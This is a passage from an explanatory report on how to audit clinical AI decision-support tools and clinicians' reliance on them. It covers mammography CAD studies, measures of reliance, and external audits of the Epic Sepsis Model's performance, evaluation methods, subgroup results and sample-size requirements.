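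The overlap affects which improvements are worth making. Strigini and his co-authors give an invented but realistic example, counting only women who have cancer:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the tool misses | 18% | 90% |

Readers using the tool miss 18.9% of the cancers. If engineers cut the tool's misses on easy cancers by 90%, its overall miss rate falls from 10.4% to 4.7%, but the readers' miss rate falls only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the tool's miss rate only to 6.7%, but lowers the readers' to 17.1%. An auditor who tested the tool alone would therefore choose the improvement on easy cancers, even though it helps readers less. Even with a perfect tool, readers would miss 16.6% of the cancers,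 unless the tool changed how they read.

Strigini and colleagues call the gap between the last two rows (4 points for easy cancers, 50 for difficult ones) an importance index, but they warn that a large gap does not prove that the tool influences anyone. The gap may instead arise because some cases in a group are easy for both reader and tool and others are hard for both.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 mammogram cases in which the tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers recalled 81% of the correctly marked cancers for further tests and 21% of those with no mark at all, a gap of 60 points. But 19 other readers, who saw the same films without the tool, recalled 90% and 46% of these cancers, so there was a gap of 44 points even without it. That leaves the fall from 46% to 21%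 on unmarked cancers, which is close to the half and the quarter in the 10,000-case example. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. When they excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on film, the recall rates for unmarked cancers became 54% without the tool and 33% with it.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

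| Measure | Definition | Requires a first judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of final decisions that match the system's output | No |
| Switching rate | Among cases where the first judgement differed from the output, share where the final decision adopts the output | Yes |
| Negative consultations | Cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement | Yes, and the correct answer |
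| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the system's | Yes |
| Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) | How well the overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones, and how readily she follows either | No, but the correct answer |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to extract from a log and the least informative. In the 10,000 cases, the overseer agrees with the system 92.2% of the time. A perfect overseer would agree 89.1% of the time, and one who dismissed every alert and looked at nothing else would agree 88.5% of the time. All three rates are high because the system is correctly silent in most cases. Even among alerts, a high rate could mean that the overseer accepts every alert or that the alerts are good.

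Agreement with the system also includes cases where the overseer would have made the same decision anyway. The switching rate excludes these cases by measuring how often overseers adopt the system's answer after first reaching a different one. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) calls this the acceptance rate. Participants predicted share prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction, and the rate counted only cases where their first prediction differed from the AI's. A switching rate of 60% may be too high or too low, depending on how often the system is right in such cases, so the paper also reports the rate separately for right and wrong AI predictions.

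Counting negative consultations, in which wrong AI advice overturns a correct judgement, isolates the harm, but the rate depends on the denominator. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. Negative consultations occurred in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But they can occur only when the pathologist starts out right and the AI is wrong. If 140 of the 560 assessments met both conditions, for example, the rate among them would be 27%. The pathologists also switched from wrong to right 29 times, so more than half of their switches across the 25% line were for the worse.

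Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since two weeks passed between the two estimates. In an earlier British trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed, readers who saw the same mammograms with and without the tool changed about 28% of their decisions, and the researchers could not rule out chance. An auditor can check for this by having some overseers judge the cases twice without the system.

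For numerical estimates, let I be the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate:

Weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If she settles on 50%, the weight is 1.5, and if she moves away from the advice to 15%, it is −0.25. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide strong reactions in either direction. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, a trivial change in her estimate can produce a huge weight.

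Rosbach and colleagues use a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

Normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

It loses the direction of the change. The move from 20% to 15% now scores 0.17, the same as a small move towards the advice. The score is undefined only when all three numbers are equal. But if the advice matches the pathologist's first estimate and she changes her mind anyway, the score is exactly 0.5, the same as if she had moved halfway towards different advice. Neither version uses the correct answer, so a high weight shows that the advice had influence, but not whether the influence was good.

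All the measures that need a first judgement depend on that judgement being the overseer's own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. Auditors should therefore collect unaided judgements before staff start using a system, because judgements collected later may already be influenced by it.

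### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. The hit rate H is the share of right outputs that the overseer follows, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong outputs that she follows:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0. The theory's term for d′ is "sensitivity", but this is a different measure from the share of true cases that a system flags. An overseer who follows right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means she leans towards rejecting outputs, and a negative c means she leans towards following them.

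For the alerts in the 10,000-case example, H is 0.60 and F is 0.30, so d′ is 0.78 and c is 0.14. In Berger and colleagues' data, people whose first judgement differed from the AI's adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so these people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to take either.

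A rate of 0 or 1 makes z infinite, and such rates are common when an overseer sees only a few wrong outputs. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, applies the usual correction of adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, an overseer who follows ten right outputs out of ten has a hit rate of 0.95 instead of 1.

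Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. If a hit is defined as rejecting a wrong output instead of accepting a correct one, sensitivity (d′) stays the same and the criterion (c) changes sign.

The theory also helps to judge how much reliance on silence is reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the overseer a stricter criterion for acting after silence than after an alert, because a true case is less likely after silence. In the example, the probability of a true case is 15.7% after an alert and 1.4% after silence. If the overseer should act once that probability reaches 10%, then without the system her own evidence must be at least 3.6 times as likely in a true case as in a non-case. The required ratio is 0.6 after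 an alert and 8.1 after silence.

Suppose that her evidence follows the standard model of two equal bell curves, and that her errors are unrelated to the system's. If she finds half of the true cases without the system, she should find only about 31% of the unflagged ones under the stricter criterion. About 23 of the 30 additional misses in the example would then come from sensibly taking the lack of a flag into account, which would also prevent about 325 needless interventions. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They object to calling such misses "complacency", because the operator has correctly learned that the lack of a flag usually means no danger.

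### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining overreliance as following a wrong output, because this judges a decision by information the overseer did not have. If a system is right in 90% of disagreements and the overseer cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong, following it every time is the best policy, but the usual definition would count one in ten of those decisions as overreliance.

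They define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when the person's own judgement differs from it, which is the switching rate. They then compare four payoffs:

- R0, the baseline: the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- R, the benchmark: the payoff of a rational decision-maker who sees both judgements and the case, and chooses the more promising judgement each time.
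- Rm: the best payoff available to someone who follows the AI as often as the real overseer does, but on the most suitable cases.
- B: the real overseer's payoff.

Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

In an invented example, a person and an AI system disagree about 100 X-ray images. Sixty images are sharp, and the system is right on 48 of them. The other 40 are blurred, and the system is right on 12. The person is right whenever the system is wrong.

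| Policy | Times the system is followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the person | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the system (R0) | 100 | 60 |
| Follow the system on sharp images only (R) | 60 | 76 |
| Follow it on all sharp images and half the blurred ones (Rm) | 80 | 68 |
| Follow it 80 times, regardless of the image (B) | 80 | 56 |
| Follow it 60 times, regardless of the image | 60 | 52 |

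An overseer who follows the system 80 times without regard to the image has a reliance loss of 8/16, or 50%, and a discrimination loss of 12/16, or 75%. Together they exceed 100% because she does worse than the baseline. She relies on the system too much, but relying on it less won't help unless she learns which images it reads badly. If a manager persuades her to follow it only 60 times, the ideal level, and she still ignores the image, her correct decisions fall from 56 to 52.

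Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on answering law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from also using the participants' judgements. In a study of predictions of re-arrest, people who recorded their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

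The benchmark R is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed outcomes as if the rational decision-maker had known them, which overstates what anyone could have achieved and inflates the losses in absolute terms. They report the same conclusions from a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also applies only to a choice between two recommendations, and an auditor cannot tell from a discrimination loss whether the overseer misjudged the system or herself. The framework is still more useful to an auditor than a count of how often overseers followed wrong advice, because the two losses call for different remedies.

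### What a time limit changes

An overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones only if she checks the case. Let k be the share of outputs that she checks. Of those, she follows a share h of the right ones and a smaller share f of the wrong ones. She follows a share g of the outputs she does not check, whether they are right or wrong:

P(follows | right) = k × h + (1 − k) × g

P(follows | wrong) = k × f + (1 − k) × g

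The difference between the two is k × (h − f). The overseer in the 10,000-case example might check half of the alerts, acting on 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones that she checks, and on 40% of those she doesn't check. Overall, she would then act on 60% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, as assumed above. If a time limit halves her checking, these rates become 50% and 35%. She now acts on 90 true alerts and about 340 false ones, and net benefit falls from 0.0076 to 0.0052, although the system is the same.

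Under a time limit, an overseer will accept more outputs if she usually accepts what she cannot check, and fewer if she usually dismisses it. This may be one reason the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, reliance rose, with the average normalised weight going from 0.48 to 0.54. In either case, her decisions depend less on whether the output is right, which an auditor would see as a lower d′. In Guo and colleagues' terms, less checking causes discrimination loss, and a poor habit of accepting or dismissing unchecked outputs can add reliance loss.

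False alerts also harm decisions on unflagged cases, because they leave the overseer less time to look for what the system missed. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can happen even to someone who does not trust the system at all. They also warn that requiring a provisional decision before the output appears, a common safeguard against bias, may add to the time pressure. This is a problem for auditors because most measures of reliance need that first judgement, and asking a hurried nurse for one changes the task whose errors they are trying to measure.

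## Audits on stored cases: the sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the electronic health record software that Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of American hospitals. It scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own alert threshold. The software stores the scores, so auditors can later compare them with what happened to the patients. Several teams have done this and reported AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94. Epic replaced the model during the years of these audits, which explains some of the range. Much of the rest comes from the auditors' choices about which scores to count and which patients to call septic.

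### Version 1 in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Three years later, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an audit of the model covering 38,455 hospitalizations there, 2,552 (7%) with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's threshold score of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%.

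The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and 843 of those patients (12.1%) had sepsis. Among patients without an alert, 1,709 (5.4%) had sepsis. By the decision-curve rule given earlier, acting on these alerts makes sense only for staff whose threshold for action is between 5.4% and 12.1%.

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's argument that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and had left out the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have pushed sensitivity below 33%, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

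Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified its cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning, though he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis. An Epic spokesperson replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that sepsis has no universally accepted definition. For version 2, Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs.

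Five years later, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside tests of Epic's models. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. The pooled data covered 922,754 patients but came from only three studies. Two were from Michigan and had overlapping dates, and the third supplied nine of the eleven sites. Across those nine hospitals, which belong to one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and Patel and colleagues warn that the average is therefore a poor guide to any one hospital. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models. That is correct for the sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using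 version 1 in August 2025.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 is a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) audited it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

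| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, one result per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV of single scores, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| PPV of single scores, sepsis later in the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |
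| Median lead time before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Version 1, running unseen in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. But even at the best of the four sites, about three in four patients flagged by the new model did not develop sepsis.

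The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to install the model. A threshold of 14 in Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold in Michigan would miss many more cases than intended. The hospital could not detect this problem from the AUROC, which does not predict the PPV either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

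The 60% was also calculated without some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Nobody could have received a usable alert for them, and if they count as misses, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. At Emory, where the exclusion removed 10% of cases, it falls only to 54%.

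### One result per stay, or one per score

Auditors have two main ways of handling the hundreds of scores that one patient can accumulate. In an encounter-level evaluation, the auditor keeps one score per stay, usually the highest score before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. In a prediction-level evaluation, the auditor keeps every score and checks whether sepsis began within a fixed period after each one. This period is called the horizon.

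The 10,000-case example shows how far apart the two can be. Treat each case as a hospital stay, so that the PPV of 15.7% is an encounter-level figure. Now suppose that each of the 970 flagged patients without sepsis stays above the threshold for six hours. At four scores an hour, they produce 23,280 high scores, all wrong. Suppose also that each of the 180 flagged patients with sepsis has 20 high scores, ten in the last four hours before onset and ten earlier. With a four-hour horizon, only the later ones are correct:

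PPV = 1,800 / (1,800 + 1,800 + 23,280) = 6.7%

Sensitivity changes too. If the software scored all 300 septic patients throughout their last four hours, it produced 16 scores for each, or 4,800 altogether. Only 1,800 of these were high, so sensitivity is 37.5% instead of 60%, even though the model, the patients and the threshold are the same.

At the four health systems, the PPV was 13–26% when calculated per encounter but 2–4% when calculated per score with a four-hour horizon. The horizon accounts for most of this difference. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct if sepsis began at any later point in the stay, the PPV returned to or near its encounter-level value at every system except Emory.

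Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a large gap in the AUROC as well. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of them with sepsis, in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where version 2 was running in silent mode without local retraining. For the encounter-level evaluation, they took each patient's highest score, using the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the whole stay for the rest. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. For the prediction-level evaluation, they took the highest score of the previous two hours, every hour from two hours after admission, and checked for sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

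Tuttle and colleagues argue that the encounter-level figure is biased upwards. To choose the eight-hour window for a septic patient, the auditor has to know when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knew. The count therefore leaves out any false alerts earlier in that patient's stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alert.

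The bias can also lower a model's AUROC. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Lichtner (2026) tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. The scores of septic patients stopped at onset, while those of other patients continued until discharge or for a week. A longer series of scores tends to have a higher maximum by chance alone. When Lichtner cut the other patients' records to matching lengths, the encounter-level AUROC rose by 0.08. An auditor who reports an AUROC based on each patient's highest score should therefore also report how long she observed each group.

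The Tufts figure of 0.62 also needs some caution. Wong and colleagues' prediction-level AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon at Mass General Brigham, also in the Boston area. Both had locally trained versions, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The calculation may account for another part. The Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so the model had to rank patients who had all been in hospital equally long. When an auditor pools all hours, the model also benefits from giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins (72% of it within 12 hours at Tufts). Those higher early scores add little for an emergency department nurse, who already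 knows that her patients have just arrived.

### Which evaluation matches the nurse's experience

A nurse receives alerts one at a time, without knowing which patients will turn out to be septic, and has to decide whether each one needs something done now. Prediction-level PPV with a short horizon reflects that experience better than any encounter-level figure. If she learns from experience how much to trust an alert, the relevant number at Tufts is nearer to 4% than to 14.5%. Encounter-level evaluation fits systems whose output leads to one decision per stay. Wong and colleagues give the example of adding a patient to a sepsis watchlist, for which staff would have to assess four to eight high scores for each correct one.

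Prediction-level evaluation also has weaknesses. It counts scores, but the nurse sees alerts, and six hours above the threshold may produce 24 high scores and a single alert. The results depend on the horizon the auditor chooses. With an eight-hour horizon, an alert nine hours before onset counts as false, although it may be very useful to the nurse. Patients who stay for weeks supply most of the scores unless the auditor gives them less weight, as Lichtner did.

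The obvious compromise is to count each alert that would have appeared on a screen once, and to report the PPV for both a short horizon and the rest of the stay. To count the alerts, the auditor has to know the hospital's rule for repeat alerts.

### Muting repeat alerts

Most hospitals would not tolerate an alert every 15 minutes for the same patient, so many let staff mute repeats for several hours. In Lichtner's Berlin data, at a threshold that caught 80% of the time points shortly before sepsis, patients without sepsis set off 0.55 alerts an hour each, or 0.14 with four hours of muting. A nurse watching ten such patients would get an alert about every 43 minutes instead of every 11. Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting and also found far fewer alerts, but the PPV stayed low, because muting reduces the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

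At Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts block later correct ones. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold at 2 a.m. and sepsis begins at 11 a.m. With an eight-hour horizon, the 2 a.m. alert comes an hour too early to count as correct. The software then mutes all alerts until 10 a.m., including those from 3 a.m. onward that would have counted as correct.

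This is a real risk, but 0.53 probably overstates it. Muting affects only scores above the threshold, whereas the AUROC depends on the order of all scores, so the number of alerts and their PPV would describe the effect better. More importantly, the patient in the example did get an alert. The muting afterwards did no harm if the nurse examined her at 2 a.m. and kept an eye on her, but if the nurse dismissed the alert in two seconds, it meant that no further alert could prompt an examination for seven hours.

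### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the first alert and the onset of sepsis. The median ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems and was 2 hours at Tufts. These figures cover only the cases the model caught, so a model that caught only one in ten patients with sepsis would look excellent on this measure if it caught them early.

An alert can also come long before sepsis without having predicted it. In Oregon, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had their first alert more than 81 hours before sepsis began. Some of them may already have been sick in a way that pointed to sepsis. Others probably had a high score for another reason and caught an infection days later. Lowering the alert threshold lengthens lead times because scores cross it sooner, but it also adds false alerts.

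The end point is also uncertain. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read case descriptions based on eight real sepsis patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. By that standard, an alert with Emory's median lead time of 1.9 hours comes about five hours late. People reading a case description have more time and fewer distractions than a nurse on a ward, so real treatment may well start later than they said. But an auditor who reports lead time before Sepsis-3 is using an end point by which good clinicians may already have acted.

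### When clinicians already suspect sepsis

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for that earlier moment in the records. They went back to version 1 in Michigan, with 77,582 hospitalizations, and treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the same model three times, each time with fewer of its scores:

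| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, which are useless as predictions. The drop between the second and third rows is more revealing. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and clinicians prescribe antibiotics for sepsis only when they suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that some of the data probably encoded the clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The order raises the score, which sets off an alert for sepsis the clinician already suspects. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The model's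 AUROC was 0.53 before blood-culture orders and 0.61 before fluids, which fits the explanation, since doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

The drop comes partly from leakage and partly from having less data of any kind earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's. Lichtner's result suggests another possible cause. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score in each stay, and cutting septic patients' records at the first order gave those patients less time to reach a high score. This would help explain why the AUROC was below 0.5, since an uninformative model should score about 0.5. The finding that version 1 added little before clinicians acted is still convincing,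 but 0.47 probably understates the model's performance.

Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan, but in Oregon a quarter of the correct alerts gave no lead.

Dutta and colleagues also conclude that version 2 performs well before treatment, though their results vary with the cutoff. With the Sepsis-3 definition, stopping at blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve rose, so that cutoff may have changed the mix of patients as well as the model's task. The paper lists medications and procedures among version 2's inputs, so auditors should keep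 running this test.

### Changing the definition of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues mainly asked how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 encounters and compared its scores with three definitions that American hospitals use. Sepsis-3 dates onset to the first culture or antibiotic. SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's quality reporting, relies on signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

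| Definition | Base rate | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

(The PPVs and lead times are for thresholds chosen with the Youden index.) All three rows use the same scores and patients. A vendor who wanted the best AUROC would choose SEP-1, and one who wanted the best PPV would choose Sepsis-3, which is also the definition the model learned from. Both could publish accurate figures, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 could arise without an error on either side. An auditor should therefore choose the definition of sepsis before looking at the scores.

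Sepsis-3 also misses patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. In Wong and colleagues' audit, a patient counted as a sepsis case only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert for a patient with unrecognised sepsis therefore counted as false, even though these are the patients for whom an alert would have been most valuable. Physicians could find some of them by reviewing charts, but 227,091 encounters are too many to review by hand.

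### What staff would have done with the alert

In the 2021 Michigan audit, 660 of the 843 correctly flagged patients received timely antibiotics anyway, and the other 183 did not. The Michigan researchers reported this as a failing because those 183 were only 7% of all patients with sepsis. Jercich reports that Epic cited the same 183 as patients whom the model would probably have identified and who might otherwise have been missed.

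Neither side could know how many of the 183 patients would have been treated sooner with an alert. The researchers had excluded hospitalizations in which staff could see the alerts, which kept the scores from influencing the outcomes but left no responses to study. Assuming that staff act on a fixed share of alerts would not help, because these patients' clinicians had not treated them in time even though they could examine them, and the effect of an alert would depend on the reason. The clinicians might have looked again, seen nothing and dismissed the alert if the signs were faint, but they might have acted on it if they had been busy elsewhere.

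The time staff would spend on the alerts is easier to estimate. At the earlier figure of 106 seconds per investigated alert, checking each of the 6,971 flagged patients once would take about 205 hours, or 67 minutes for each of the 183. That time would be worthwhile if most of the 183 got antibiotics earlier, but wasted if staff dismissed the alerts, and the stored records would be the same in either case.

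## Audits by subgroup

At a threshold of 25, the Tufts audit of the Epic Sepsis Model's second version found an encounter-level sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated these figures by age, sex and race, with the same threshold for everyone:

| Group | Sepsis cases | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
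| 34 to 69 | 445 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| Men | 555 | 3.8% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Women | 494 | 2.9% | 58.9% | 88.7% | 13.4% | 0.86 |
| White | 775 | 3.9% | 63.1% | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.84 |
| Asian | 93 | 2.9% | 59.1% | 88.3% | 13.2% | 0.85 |
| Black | 77 | 1.9% | 59.7% | 94.0% | 16.3% | 0.89 |

The model caught 19 of the 54 septic patients under 34, and 369 of the 550 over 69. It also flagged about a third of all patients over 69, most of them wrongly, but only 1% of those under 34.

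The model ranked young patients by risk more accurately than old patients, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.75, so its lower sensitivity for the young does not prove that it is worse at assessing them. Few young patients have a high risk of sepsis, so a single threshold leaves most of them below it, including many who do become septic. Comparing only AUROCs would therefore have led an auditor to the opposite conclusion from comparing only sensitivities about which age group the model served better.

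### How much 54 cases can show

The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity s measured on n true cases is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For the youngest group, the margin is 13 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could be from 22% to 48%. For the oldest group, it is 4 points. The gap between the groups is real but could be as small as 19 points or as large as 45.

Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups. The sensitivities are close, but with only 77 sepsis cases among Black patients, the data are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 15 points lower to 8 points higher than for White patients. The gap in specificity is much more certain because it is based on thousands of patients. Among patients without sepsis, 15.3% of White patients set off a false alert, compared with 6.0% of Black patients. Age may explain much of this gap if the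 White patients were older, but the published table does not break down the results for each racial group by age.

Wong and colleagues included a fairness audit in their study of four health systems. For each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity, they reported the rate of sepsis, the spread of scores and the AUROC. They found that performance closely followed the base rate. This is mildly reassuring, but the Tufts results show that a good AUROC can accompany low sensitivity at the threshold in use. Some groups also had very few sepsis cases, with 53 among Black patients at Oregon and 30 among Asian patients at MetroHealth. At a sensitivity of 60%, the margins of error would be 13 and 18 percentage points.

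### The size of sample needed

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest a 95% interval no wider than 10 points, or 5 points either way. For a sensitivity of 60%, this requires

True cases = s(1 − s) / (margin / 1.96)² = 0.24 / (0.05 / 1.96)² ≈ 369

At a base rate of 3%, an auditor needs about 12,300 people from a subgroup to find 369 true cases. If the subgroup makes up 5% of the population, she needs 246,000 people overall, more than the four health systems had combined. At Tufts, where the audit covered two and a half months, collecting 369 cases of sepsis in patients under 34 would take about 17 months.

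*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends an older, less demanding rule of at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. The youngest group at Tufts has too few events to meet even this rule, as do the Black and Asian groups.

Other measures need far fewer people. At the rates in the 10,000-case example, estimating specificity to within 5 points takes only about 140 non-cases. Estimating the PPV to within 5 points takes 203 alerts, or about 1,800 people, though that is a wide margin for a PPV of 15.7%. An audit of a small group can therefore estimate false alerts precisely but missed cases only very roughly.

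Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that, for equal numbers of true cases in each group, reduces to

True cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / gap²

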